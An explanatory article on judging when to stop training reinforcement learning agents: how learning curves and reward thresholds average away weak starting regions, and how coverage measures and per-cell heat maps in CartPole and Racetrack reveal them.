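# Choosing How Long to Train a Reinforcement Learning Agent from Its Learning Curve

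## What a learning curve measures and what it averages away

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. It acts in an environment, often a simulator, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Practitioners have no list of correct decisions to check the agent against, so they usually judge when training is complete from a learning curve, a plot of average reward per episode against the amount of training. They stop when the curve flattens or passes a preset reward threshold.

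### States, returns and values

Suppose a simulated delivery car has to reach a depot in a small town. The *state* is the car's position, heading and speed at one moment. An *action* is one setting of the steering wheel and pedals. The *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes partly at random. An *episode* runs from a starting position until the car reaches the depot or hits something.

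Suppose the simulator gives a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. The *return* of an episode is its total reward, so it is 1 for a delivery and 0 for a crash. Many tasks also discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that comes t steps into the episode by γ^t, with γ a little below 1, which would make a slow delivery count for less than a quick one. We don't discount rewards in the delivery example.

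The *value* of a state, V(s), is the average return over all the episodes that could follow from s under a given policy. For the delivery car it is simply the probability of arriving. *Expected return* averages once more, over the places where episodes begin. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, write it as the mean of V(s) when s comes from a start-state distribution D, and Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same quantity as their definition of a policy's performance. If one groups the starting states into regions, it becomes a weighted sum:

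J = Σ (probability of starting in region r) × (average value from region r)

A learning curve estimates J as training proceeds. With 100 regions, the equation combines 100 values into a single number, so many different policies share the same J.

### One number for a hundred regions

Suppose the town has 100 blocks, five of them across a narrow bridge, and each episode is equally likely to start in any block. At some point in training, the car succeeds with probability 0.99 when it starts in one of the 95 other blocks and 0.20 when it starts in one of the five across the bridge. With further training, these probabilities change as follows:

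| Starting blocks | Share of starts | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 ordinary blocks | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 5 across the bridge | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| All blocks (J) | 1.00 | 0.9505 | 0.955 |

J has gone up even though the car is now half as likely to complete a delivery from across the bridge, where it was already bad. The increase comes from a gain of 0.01 on each of 95 blocks, which outweighs a loss of 0.10 on each of the five across the bridge.

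In principle, results on the five blocks did not have to get worse for results on the other 95 to improve. Kakade and Langford recall a well-known result that some policy maximises the value of every state at once. That result covers all possible policies, though, and a neural network of fixed size can represent only some of them. Among those, a policy that does best under one weighting of the states may do poorly under another.

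Practitioners also have to estimate J from a limited number of episodes, often the latest 100. With a success rate near 0.95, the standard error of a 100-episode average is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about 0.02. The rise in the table is 0.0045, roughly a fifth of that. On average, 100 episodes contain about five crashes before the extra training and four or five after it. Separating the two policies by two standard errors would take about 18,000 episodes from each.

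Averaging over more episodes would eventually reveal the change in J, but it would never reveal the weakness across the bridge, because a policy that succeeds 95% of the time from every block also crashes about five times in 100. Finding the weakness requires recording the results separately for each block. Suppose a tester runs five episodes from every block, 500 in all, and flags each block with two or more crashes. This rule catches a block with a success rate of 0.20 more than 99% of the time, and it wrongly flags a block with a rate of 0.99 about once in a thousand. So 500 episodes are enough to find the bad blocks, provided the tester has drawn the regions sensibly. If the policy failed only from a single driveway, the average for its block could hide the problem, just as J hides a bad block. Finer maps, with a measured success rate for every starting cell, exist for simulated racing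 tracks.

### The averages inside a plotted curve

J describes one fixed policy, but the line in a published figure usually shows a less strictly defined quantity. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024), a review of tracked experiments and reporting habits, notes that the vertical axis typically shows either the return during data collection or the return in separate evaluation episodes, and that some older papers do not specify which.

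The difference matters because the policy changes throughout data collection, so a moving average over the latest 100 training episodes mixes returns from many successive versions of it. If the delivery car's success rate dropped abruptly from 0.95 to 0.50, the average would still be about 0.86 twenty episodes later. Training episodes also include exploration, in which the agent deliberately takes random actions to discover alternatives. In an example from *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, the agent explores on 20% of its moves for the first 100,000 steps and then stops exploring for the next 100,000. Rewards from the two halves of the run therefore measure different behaviour.

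Echevarrieta and colleagues measured the error in this kind of average. They trained agents on seven simulated control tasks with Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm that limits the size of each policy update, and repeated each task with 30 random seeds. For reference, they ran every successive policy from the same 500 starting states. The average of the latest 50 training episodes was generally smoother than this reference and often rose too steadily. When performance dropped, the training average showed a later or smaller drop, or none. On some tasks, including a lunar lander and a swimmer, a longer window increased the error because it included episodes from policies that no longer resembled the current one.

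Separate test episodes did much better, even when there were few of them. Testing from five starting states put the successive policies in nearly the same order as testing from 500, with average rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.98 depending on the task. This suggests that a few test episodes can reveal a large collapse. It doesn't show that they can detect a change as small as the one in the table, because the policies in a whole training run differ from one another far more than 0.9505 differs from 0.955.

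Authors often smooth the line again for display. For example, the learning-curve figures in *Quantum Optical Reinforcement Learning via Spectrum-Resolved Hong-Ou-Mandel Interference* (2026) use an exponential moving average, which blends each new return into a running average, and the paper picks the comparison run with the highest 100-episode moving average. That paper states its smoothing explicitly, but according to *Open RL Benchmark*, most authors give too little detail for anyone to reproduce theirs. Smoothing can mislead a decision about when to stop training because, as Echevarrieta and colleagues point out, it can make the last policy look like the best one when an earlier policy was better.

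The curve also averages over random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a run, such as the network's initial weights and the random events in the simulator. The same algorithm can produce very different agents from different seeds. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 agents on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must escape a valley. They used the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The mean final return was about −425, but the most likely result for a single agent was near −450, and some agents reached about −250. On another small task, PuddleWorld, about 5% of DQN runs ended very badly, so a batch of ten runs has a 60% chance of containing none of them.

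A mean over seeds is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to keep training one particular policy. The shaded band around the mean may not help either. Patterson and colleagues stress that a confidence interval expresses uncertainty about the mean, so it shrinks as the number of runs grows, no matter how much the individual agents differ.

### Rarely visited states are also rarely trained

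A state can carry little weight in J because few episodes begin there, and it can carry little weight because the policy seldom passes through it. *State visitation* covers both. Kakade and Langford define it for a state s by adding up the probabilities that the agent is in s at each time step, with later steps discounted:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t × Pr(the agent is in s at step t)

The same quantity appears in the training rule. Policy-gradient methods, such as Proximal Policy Optimization, adjust the policy in the direction that increases J fastest. That direction is a sum over states, with each state's contribution weighted by d(s), so a possible improvement in a state the agent almost never visits has almost no influence on the update. Kakade and Langford call this the fundamental problem with policy gradients. They describe the objective as "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely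 states", even where the agent needs that improvement to get close to the best achievable reward.

In the town, a car that starts in an ordinary block has no reason to cross the bridge. Only one episode in 20 gives the agent any practice there, and if the car crashes at the far end of the bridge, the agent gets no experience of the bridge itself from that episode. Eliminating every crash from the five blocks would raise J by only 0.04. The blocks that barely affect the average are thus the ones where the agent has the least data and where improvement would add the least to the training objective.

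Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give a theoretical measure of how much this can slow training. They divide the fraction of time that an optimal policy spends in each state by the probability that training starts there, and call the largest ratio the distribution mismatch coefficient. For one basic method, their bound on the number of training iterations grows with the square of this coefficient, so halving the starts in the worst-covered state would quadruple the bound. They also prove that first-order methods, which use only the gradient, cannot avoid this kind of dependence even when the gradient is exact. The natural policy gradient, which rescales each step, avoids it in the exact case but not when the method has to approximate the values.

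Experiments on small problems, where researchers can check every state, support the same conclusion. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, used a grid of four rooms with a reward of 5 ten steps from the start and a reward of 10 seventeen steps away. They measured both the return from the usual start and the distance between the policy's values and the best attainable values over all states. Starting episodes more often in rarely visited states improved the policy over a larger part of the grid, about as well as starting uniformly at random. None of the methods came close to the best values everywhere, which the researchers suspect was partly due to a fixed learning step size.

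*Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (2026) includes an inventory-control task. When the policy that gathered the data explored one corner of the state space, the value estimates were accurate there but unreliable outside the area it reached. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), agents trained on a planning puzzle about spanners and nuts failed on instances with more of either than the training instances had. When the researchers replaced sampled value estimates with an exact calculation over all states, the resulting policy solved every test instance. They suspect that sampling had included too few dead ends, states from which success is impossible. The exact calculation works only for small instances, so it is more useful for diagnosing the fault than for fixing it.

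### Has learning finished, and is the policy reliable?

Deciding whether to stop training involves two separate questions: whether further training would bring a worthwhile improvement, and whether the policy is reliable everywhere people will use it.

The usual way to judge whether an agent has finished learning is by the shape of its curve. Patterson and colleagues advise that a curve still rising probably shows early learning, and that one that has been flat for many steps shows the agent's final performance. This is a sensible rule of thumb, and they suggest running the agent for longer to check. But Kakade and Langford construct cases in which that check would take extremely long. In one, the agent moves along a row of 50 states where random moves tend to carry it away from the goal. It would need about 10^15 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, and until then it has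 nothing to learn from.

Their other example has only two states, i and j. The agent at first spends 80% of its time in i and 20% in j. As it learns in i, it becomes more likely to stay there, so it visits j less often and learns more slowly in j. The share of its time spent in j falls as low as one part in ten million, and average reward settles on an extremely flat plateau. Bad luck in sampling is not the cause, because this is an idealised calculation with infinitesimally small learning steps. A good policy may still emerge after tens of millions of steps.

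A policy's reliability depends on where people will use it, and J measures performance only for the start-state distribution used in training. *Entropy Regularization with Discounted Future State Distribution in Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that a policy that is optimal for one distribution of starting states may not be optimal for another. In the delivery town, the extra training in the table improves the overall success rate only if fewer than one delivery in eleven begins across the bridge. If half of them did, the later policy would succeed 55% of the time and the earlier one 59.5%, even though the earlier policy is lower on the learning curve.

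## CartPole: stopping at a reward threshold, and measuring which states were visited

Researchers often test reinforcement learning algorithms on CartPole, a small balancing task. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and at every step the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. According to *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, the standard library of such tasks, the agent earns a reward of 1 per step. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The return is therefore the number of steps the agent lasted, up to 500.

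The page also gives a reward threshold of 475. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kusari, 2020) describes the convention that training is complete when the agent averages at least 475 over 100 consecutive episodes. An earlier version of the task stopped at 200 steps, and OpenAI Gym's *Leaderboard* defined "solving" it as an average of 195 over 100 consecutive trials. The *Leaderboard* was a community page for Gym, the library that preceded Gymnasium. For tasks with such a threshold, it listed how many episodes each user's agent had needed before solving them.

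### What an average of 475 permits

Suppose an agent balances the pole for all 500 steps in 95 episodes and drops it after 10 steps in the other five. Its average is

(95 × 500 + 5 × 10) / 100 = 475.5

so it passes. A sixth early fall would bring the average down to 470.6, and it would fail. More generally, an agent passes if it loses no more than 2,500 steps in total over the 100 episodes. It could fall ten times at step 250, or it could fall in every single episode at step 475. The threshold therefore puts no limit on how often the agent fails, and anyone who cares about falls has to count them separately.

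An agent can also pass the threshold by luck, because the training program usually checks the average after every episode and stops at the first pass. For example, a policy that falls at step 10 in 8% of episodes and is otherwise perfect has an expected return of about 461, but it has an 18% chance of falling five times or fewer in a given 100 episodes, which is enough to pass. Over 1,000 episodes, the ten non-overlapping windows alone give it about an 86% chance of passing at least once. A simple remedy is to freeze the policy after it passes and test it on another 100 episodes, where its chance of passing is again 18%.

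Those extra episodes would still begin nearly the same way. Gymnasium draws each of the four starting values between −0.05 and 0.05, which puts the pole within about 3 degrees of upright and the cart almost exactly in the centre. An agent can therefore pass without ever starting from a 10-degree lean. Testers can widen the starting range in Gymnasium, and researchers have built automated searches for situations where trained CartPole agents fail.

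Reaching a threshold shows that an agent has met the task's standard only if the score is calculated with the task's own rewards. One user's entry for a car-racing task on the OpenAI Gym leaderboard had an average of 901, just above the threshold of 900, but the user had added some points back whenever the car died, in both training and evaluation. Another user tested the agent with the unaltered score and got 820. Some tasks, such as the pendulum task on the same page, have no threshold, so users need another way to decide when to stop.

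### Other stopping rules

The simplest alternative is to stop after a fixed number of episodes. This makes the compute needed predictable, but it doesn't test for convergence, so training may end while the agent is still improving quickly. In *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments*, Sefrin, Radons and colleagues (2025) trained agents to catch a moving target in a small maze. Their non-quantum agent succeeded 69.3% of the time after 100 episodes and 97.9% after 250.

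In a separate set of runs, they stopped training after k successes in the last n tries. If yᵢ is 1 for a success in episode i and 0 for a failure, the rule is to stop at episode t when

yₜ₋ₙ₊₁ + … + yₜ ≥ k

With k = 4 and n = 5, the ordinary agent stopped after 94 episodes on average, close to the point where the fixed-length runs succeeded 69% of the time. A short lucky streak can trigger this rule before the agent has converged. A policy that succeeds 69% of the time passes a given set of five tries about half the time, and one that succeeds 50% of the time passes about 19% of the time.

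Other rules look for a flat curve instead of a high one. Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents inside neural networks that stood in for CartPole and a similar task. A return in one of these artificial environments may say little about performance on the real task, so the usual threshold was no help there. They stopped when

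|M₁₀ − M₂₀| / |M₂₀| ≤ 0.01

where M₁₀ and M₂₀ are moving averages of the return over the last 10 and 20 episodes, or after 1,000 episodes at most. The danger is that an agent that has learned nothing can also have a flat curve. If a task costs 1 point per step until the agent reaches a goal, and cuts episodes off at 200 steps, an agent that never reaches the goal scores −200 every time. The two averages are then identical, and training stops almost immediately. Long plateaus before learning also occur in real training runs.

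Dixit and ElSheikh (2022), in *Robust optimal well control using an adaptive multi-grid reinforcement learning framework*, required the curve to stay flat for longer. Their agents controlled wells that flush contaminated water out of underground rock. After each policy update i, they averaged the return Rᵢ over a fixed set of simulated rock samples and calculated

δᵢ = |Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁| / max(Rᵢ₋₁, ε)

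where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. They treated the policy as converged when δᵢ had stayed below a chosen tolerance for n consecutive updates. This makes a single coincidence less of a problem, but the rule can still mistake slow progress for none. A return that grows by 0.5% per update always satisfies a tolerance of 1%, although 100 such updates would raise it by 65%. The formula also suits only positive returns, because a negative return shrinks the denominator to ε and makes even a tiny change look enormous.

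*UniBYD* (2025), a method for training robots to handle objects, trains for at least 150 epochs, then stops when the slope of the reward curve is at most 0.0001 over three different window lengths. Using several windows filters out brief fluctuations. But a steadily falling reward also meets this condition because its slope is negative, so a policy that is getting worse could count as converged.

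Extra conditions can prevent some of these mistakes. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026), a four-legged robot moves on to its next behaviour when the mean returns of two consecutive windows of 50,000 episodes differ by no more than 5% and by no more than one standard deviation. The latest mean must also be at least 500, and the check begins only after 250 million steps. These two requirements keep the robot from moving on because of a plateau at the start of training, but not because of a later one at a mediocre return above 500. The phase ends at 1.5 billion steps even if the conditions haven't been met.

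A patience rule instead stops training after a set period without a new best result. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) sets this period to 5,000 episodes, or 50 successive evaluations, because policies in preliminary runs often deteriorated for several thousand episodes and then recovered to a higher level than before. A shorter period would have stopped training before the recovery.

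If training continues until a plateau is confirmed, the reward may collapse first. Solbach and Tsotsos (2025), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning in 3D Visuospatial Tasks Through Human-Informed Curriculum Design*, trained agents to judge whether two objects had the same shape, and stopped when the reward had been flat for at least 5 million episodes. In one run, the reward began to level off at around 14 million episodes but suddenly dropped to zero at 18 million, before the waiting period was over. Saving checkpoints during training would limit the loss from such a collapse to computing time.

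A 2025 review, *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods*, notes that stopping criteria are especially hard to define in reinforcement learning because performance can oscillate as the agent explores and its policy changes. A more basic limitation of all the rules so far is that they depend on results from whichever states the agent happened to encounter.

### Kusari's coverage measure

Kusari argued that judging training by reward per episode assumes that the simulator has shown the agent the whole state space. Hardware engineers have a way of checking a similar assumption about their tests, which is to measure coverage, the share of a design that the tests have exercised. Kusari adapted the idea to reinforcement learning in a measure called Approximate Pseudo-Coverage (APC). It works as follows:

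1. Run k episodes and store the visited states in a buffer.
2. Embed these states in two dimensions with t-SNE, a technique that places points on a flat map so that close neighbours in the original space stay close together.
3. Lay a regular grid over the map, with a cell size chosen by the user.
4. Count the cells that contain at least one state.
5. Empty the buffer, repeat the process for the next k episodes with the grid adjusted to the new map, and add the occupied cells to the earlier count.

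The result is a simple fraction:

APC = occupied cells / all cells in the grid

The "pseudo" in the name means that a higher value is better but no value proves that coverage is complete.

Kusari trained a deep Q-network on CartPole and mapped the visited states every 100 episodes. The map still had gaps at 600 episodes. Kusari then changed how episodes began to fill the gaps. Some episodes started from new combinations of cart position and pole angle, which a search algorithm picked by branching out into unexplored areas. The others started from a slightly altered copy of the start state with the highest return so far. With this method, almost no gaps remained by episode 400. In a comparison over 50 runs, the method raised coverage by 19.5% and reward per episode by 42.3% after 1,000 episodes. Both figures also rose in a simulated highway-driving task, where Kusari compared one run with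 the method and one without.

The gain in reward is hard to interpret because the two groups of agents started their episodes in different states. The probability of an exploratory start began at 1 and shrank by 0.2% per episode, so by episode 1,000 it was 0.998^1000, or about 0.14. About 86% of episodes at that point began close to a state that had already produced a high return. Kusari measured reward during training and reported no separate test in which both groups started from the same states. Some of the 42.3% gain may therefore reflect easier starting positions rather than better balancing.

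### Problems with the measure

The agent may have visited a state without learning what to do there. A cell counts as occupied after one visit, even if the pole was already falling and it was too late to recover. An agent that drops the pole in many different ways could easily occupy more cells than one that keeps it nearly upright. The count also includes visits by every earlier version of the policy. Schenke and Wallscheid (2021), in *Improved Exploring Starts by Kernel Density Estimation-Based State-Space Coverage Acceleration*, point out that an agent may unlearn how to handle regions it visited long ago. To prevent this, they count only recent states, so that training returns to old ones.

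The map itself introduces errors. Because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods rather than distances, a wide gap on the map may not match a wide gap in the state space. It may only separate two clusters, with no reachable states in between. The algorithm also fits a new map to each batch of episodes, so the same pole angle and speed can land in a different place each time. An agent that kept revisiting the same states could occupy new cells and appear to be exploring.

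The denominator depends on the grid. A batch of 1,000 states could fill every cell of a 20 × 20 grid, but at most 10% of a 100 × 100 grid. Kusari's grid also covers only the range of the states on the map, so a region the agent has never come near may not count as missing.

*Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how much a coverage percentage can depend on its denominator. In its epidemic-control task, three quantities with five intervals each give 125 combinations. Only 45 of them can occur, partly because the simulation never puts more than 10% of the population in hospital. The best coverage in the two experiments was 13 and 23 combinations, which is 28.9% and 51.1% of the 45, or 10.4% and 18.4% of all 125. One can work out the right denominator this way for a task with known physical limits, but a t-SNE map has no fixed axes on which to mark such limits.

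### Does better coverage produce better policies?

Schenke and Wallscheid avoided both the map and the grid by estimating the density of visited states directly in the original state space. Each new episode begins at the state x where c*(x) − ĉ(x) is largest, where c*(x) is the density the user wants and ĉ(x) is the estimated density of past visits near x. They trained 50 agents with this method and 50 with uniformly random starts. After training, they tested both groups separately under the same conditions.

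| Task | Median score, random starts | Median score, gap-filling starts |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| CartPole | 77.7% | 77.3% |
| Electric motor control | 79.6% | 88.3% |

The scores are percentages of the theoretical maximum return. In CartPole, filling the gaps made almost no difference, and Schenke and Wallscheid suggest that agents visit most of the relevant states there anyway. The method clearly helped with the electric motor, where it also narrowed the range of the middle half of the agents' scores from 9.2 percentage points to 1.7.

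This result doesn't directly contradict Kusari's. Schenke and Wallscheid used a different version of CartPole, in which episodes start from a much wider range of positions and angles, so their comparison group already had varied experience. But the result shows that better coverage doesn't necessarily improve a policy, so any benefit has to be checked in separate test episodes.

### Coverage of training data and coverage of tests

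Kusari's measure of where the training data came from is different from test coverage, which describes where someone has checked the finished policy. An agent may have seen thousands of leaning poles in training and still fail to balance them. The only way to find out is to start the finished policy from leaning positions and record the results.

*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this second job. It uses a model of the environment to rank states by how much the policy's decision there matters for safety, and tests the most important ones first. It uses the results to calculate optimistic and pessimistic safety estimates for every state in the model, and repeats the process until it can divide the states into safe and unsafe regions. It can do this after sampling only a fraction of the policy's decisions, but the guarantee covers only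 the states in the model.

*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) also counts successes rather than visits. It records the starting states from which a robot completes a task, projects them onto a simpler space, and measures the area of the smallest convex shape that encloses them. Over three rounds of self-training, the area grew from 79.7 to 94.5. This is closer to a measure of mastery than a count of visits, but a cluster of failing starts in the middle of the shape would not reduce its area.

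Training coverage can support a safety guarantee if the recorded outcomes are also checked. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) proves this for a heating and cooling controller. The data must include a recorded state within a fixed distance of every state in the operating region, and every recorded outcome must stay at least a buffer r inside the permitted temperature range. The proof derives r from limits on how sharply the outcome can change between nearby states. If both conditions hold, the unrecorded states are safe as well. With a permitted range of 20 to 24°C and a buffer of 0.5°C, for instance, the recorded temperatures would all have to lie between 20.5 and 23.5°C, so data with outcomes at 23.9°C would fail the test even if it were dense.

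The safety guidance in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) also treats coverage and learning progress separately. It asks developers to justify how completely their training data covers the conditions of use, and expects them to explain in the training plan how they will track whether the agent is learning and whether it has converged.

### Coverage as a stopping rule

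Kusari left convergence guarantees based on coverage to future work. For problems with a finite list of states and actions, Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023), in *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning*, did turn coverage into a stopping rule. The user specifies how many samples c to collect for each state s, action a and step h of the episode. The algorithm counts the visits n, and stops when

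nₕ(s, a) ≥ cₕ(s, a) for every combination of h, s and a

Until then, it rewards the agent for reaching combinations that still lack samples. Once every combination has enough samples, it can estimate the consequences of each action and calculate a near-optimal policy from those estimates. This avoids the problem that the agent may visit a state without learning to act well in it, because the final policy comes from the completed data rather than from what the agent learned along the way.

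Al-Marjani and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of episodes, and this bound depends on the combination that is hardest to reach. If even the best policy for reaching it gets there in only 1% of episodes, collecting 100 samples of it takes about 10,000 episodes on average.

CartPole's states are continuous, so the rule doesn't apply to it directly. Dividing each of the four state variables into just 20 intervals would give 160,000 states. With two actions and 500 steps, that makes 160 million combinations of state, action and step to sample. The theory also assumes that each state can be reached by some policy at every step after the first, but the cart can't get from the centre to the edge of the track in one step.

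In work with neural networks, coverage can instead be a condition for trusting another stopping rule. *DICE* (2026), a method for coordinating groups of language-model agents, estimates how much better the best available action would be than the one the agent chose, and averages this gap over the situations in its stored experience. Training stops when the average falls below 0.1. The average is an upper bound on the true shortfall, up to constant factors, if the value estimates have converged and the stored experience covers at least 80% of the reachable situations. The rule still relies on an average, though, and that average leaves out situations missing from the stored experience.

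## Racetrack: mapping a driving policy's success from every starting cell

Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game, and researchers now use it to test planning and learning algorithms. A car has to reach a goal line on a grid map without hitting a wall. The maps are small enough for a tester to run the car hundreds of times from every free cell and colour each cell by how often the car reaches the goal. The resulting heat map shows regional differences in success that a learning curve averages out.

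The state consists of the car's cell and its velocity, each a pair of whole numbers. At every step, the agent changes each component of the velocity by −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine possible accelerations. The ground is slippery, so the acceleration fails with a fixed probability (the noise), and the car then keeps its old velocity. The car moves in a straight line, and the episode ends if that line crosses a wall or the goal. A fast car needs several steps to brake, so the agent must plan ahead. The usual rewards are +100 for reaching the goal, −50 for a crash and −5 for a step standing still, with a discount factor of 0.99.

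### A higher average and a new weak spot

*Deep Statistical Model Refinement* (Meerkamp, 2020), a master's thesis at Saarland University, reproduces an experiment in which a heat map showed a loss that the learning curve did not. Other researchers there had trained a DQN agent on a standard map, Barto-big, with 20% noise. The average return rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 episodes and was highest at 90,000, so anyone relying on the curve would have kept the later policy. The average probability of reaching the goal also rose, but in an area near the start of the map the probability fell below 0.25. As in the delivery town, small gains elsewhere outweighed a serious loss in a few places.

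In a second experiment, on a ring-shaped track, every training episode began on the starting line. The agent happened to find the route around the bottom first, kept using it, and learned nothing about the top of the track. The learning curve didn't show this weakness either.

Other weak spots come from the shape of the map. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) uses two maps, Maze and River, with dead-end streets. A car that starts in a dead-end street has to drive away from the nearest goal before it can approach any goal. The standard DQN policy had much lower returns from these streets than from most other cells.

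The agent can also get little practice in difficult places, like the blocks across the bridge in the delivery town. DQN learns from random samples of a replay buffer, a large memory of individual steps. On Meerkamp's map with a short, difficult alley, the buffer contains hardly any steps from the alley, because few episodes begin there and those that do are brief. It contains many more steps from the cells just before the goal, because almost every successful episode passes through them.

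### Measuring one cell

The Saarland researchers measure each cell with deep statistical model checking, which applies a standard method for testing random systems to a policy in the form of a neural network. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the policy. The agent's decisions are now fixed, so chance alone determines what happens from a given state.
2. Choose a starting state and simulate many independent episodes from it.
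3. Record the outcome of interest for each episode, such as 1 if the car reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Average the outcomes, and use the number of episodes to bound the error of that average.

The tester doesn't need to analyse the inside of the network, only to run it. The tester chooses an allowed error ε and a small probability κ that the estimate is off by more than that. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of episodes:

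n = ln(2/κ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.05 and κ = 0.05, this comes to ln(40) / 0.005, or 738 episodes. Meerkamp's version of Maze has 606 possible starting cells, so the cost of a complete map is as follows:

| Allowed error | Confidence per cell | Episodes per cell | Episodes for Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 738 | 447,228 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 18,445 | about 11.2 million |
| 0.01 | 99% | 26,492 | about 16.1 million |

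Making the error five times smaller requires 25 times as many episodes, while going from 95% to 99% confidence requires only 44% more. The formula holds for any true success rate, so it gives more episodes than necessary for cells where the car nearly always succeeds. An error of 0.01 is still much too large for measuring very rare failures, which require other methods.

Estimating returns takes more episodes because they cover a wider range, and the formula multiplies the number of episodes by the square of that range. Racetrack returns run from −50 to 100 if one ignores the penalty for standing still, so estimating a return to within 1 point at 95% confidence would take about 41,500 episodes per cell.

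On Meerkamp's 12-core machine, a map of Maze with 738 episodes per cell took about 230 seconds, while the 1,000 training episodes between maps took about 40 seconds. At that speed, a map with an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence would take more than two hours. A smaller map with 233 starting cells took about 30 seconds. The cells can be tested independently, so using more processors can shorten these times.

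The map also gives a precise average success rate, with a standard error below 0.001 over the smaller map's 171,954 episodes. Meerkamp contrasts this with an earlier practice of saving the network with the best average return over 100 training episodes, which could favor a network just because many of those episodes happened to start near the goal. Testing every cell equally often keeps chance differences in starting position from affecting the average.

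### Why training reward and goal probability can disagree

A tester can map either the return or the probability of reaching the goal. The two usually rise together, but they can rank policies differently. Suppose a fast policy reaches the goal in 85% of episodes and crashes in the other 15%, always at step 10. A careful policy reaches it in 95% and crashes in 5%, always at step 40. Their expected returns are

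fast: 0.99^9 × (0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 50) ≈ 70.8

careful: 0.99^39 × (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50) ≈ 62.5

Training would favour the fast policy, even though it crashes three times as often. Raising the crash penalty is not an easy fix because, according to *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, an agent that faces very high penalties learns to drive in circles.

An alternative is to train directly on the probability of reaching the goal, with a reward of 1 at the goal, 0 everywhere else and no discounting. Meerkamp tried this on a small map with 50% noise. The agent learned to drive reasonably well, then lost the ability within a few thousand episodes and never recovered it. Meerkamp attributes this to the lack of discounting, which makes a cell near the goal worth hardly more than one further away and gives several actions in the same cell almost equal values. A small error in the network's estimates is then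 enough to make the agent choose badly. In one test without noise, the car spent 30 steps going back and forth over five cells. In another, it started one cell from the goal and drove away. Preventing the car from returning to an earlier state helped little, because it could cross the same cells again at a different speed.

Goal probability is thus a poor training signal here, but it is useful for testing the trained agent. The learning curve of an agent trained on discounted reward can't replace that test.

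### Using the map during training

A heat map can reveal weak regions, and if it is made during training, it can also help to repair them. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* describes a method that pauses training every L episodes, measures the policy in each region, and uses the results to direct the next L episodes. In Racetrack, each free cell is its own region, and each test of a region starts with the car at rest in that cell. The score E(r) of region r is either its goal probability or its expected return rescaled to between 0 and 1.

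One way to use the scores is to start more episodes in weak regions. If β(r) is the probability of starting in r in the original task, the new probability is

p(r) = (1 − E(r) + m) β(r) / Σ (1 − E(j) + m) β(j)

where the sum runs over all regions j. The small constant m, which was 0.2 in the experiments, ensures that even a region with a perfect score keeps some of the starts. A 2021 version of the method had no such constant in this formula. The researchers added it after finding that it made training more stable and kept the agent from forgetting what it had already learned.

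Suppose a map has 100 equally likely cells, of which 90 score 0.95 and ten score 0.25. The ten weak cells would normally get 10% of the starts. With m = 0.2, they get 30%. Without m, they would get 62.5%, leaving much less practice for the other 90.

The other way is to leave the starting positions alone and replay experience from weak regions more often. The method labels each step in the replay buffer with the region r where its episode began, and draws it for training with a probability proportional to

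(1 − E(r) + m)^α

where α controls how strongly the scores matter. At α = 0, every step is equally likely, and the experiments used α = 1. The label refers to the start of the episode because improving the result from a cell requires better decisions all along the route from it. Meerkamp also tried labelling each step with the car's current cell, but dropped the idea because it often favoured steps that were of little use for learning.

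As with Kusari's exploratory starts, changing where episodes begin changes what the training curve measures. In the example above, raising the share of starts in the weak cells from 10% to 30% would lower the average success rate from 0.88 to 0.74 without any change in the policy. Without separate tests from the original starts, a practitioner could mistake this drop for a collapse in the policy's performance.

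### Results on three maps

The experiments used 50% noise on the Barto-big and River maps and 10% on Maze, which is harder because its paths are long and narrow. In the version that *DSMC Evaluation Stages* describes, each agent trained for 10,000 episodes before the first pause and then for ten more blocks of 10,000, for a total of 110,000. The comparison agents, ordinary DQN and a DQN that replays surprising experience more often, trained for the same total.

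The main measure was the variance of the return across the map's cells. In the 2021 experiments, which averaged several training runs, evaluation stages reduced this variance by up to about half on Maze and River and raised the average return somewhat. On Barto-big, the variance was about the same as with ordinary DQN, which the researchers attribute to the map's simpler structure. Counts of the cells seen in training on River confirmed that the method had shifted practice towards the weak areas.

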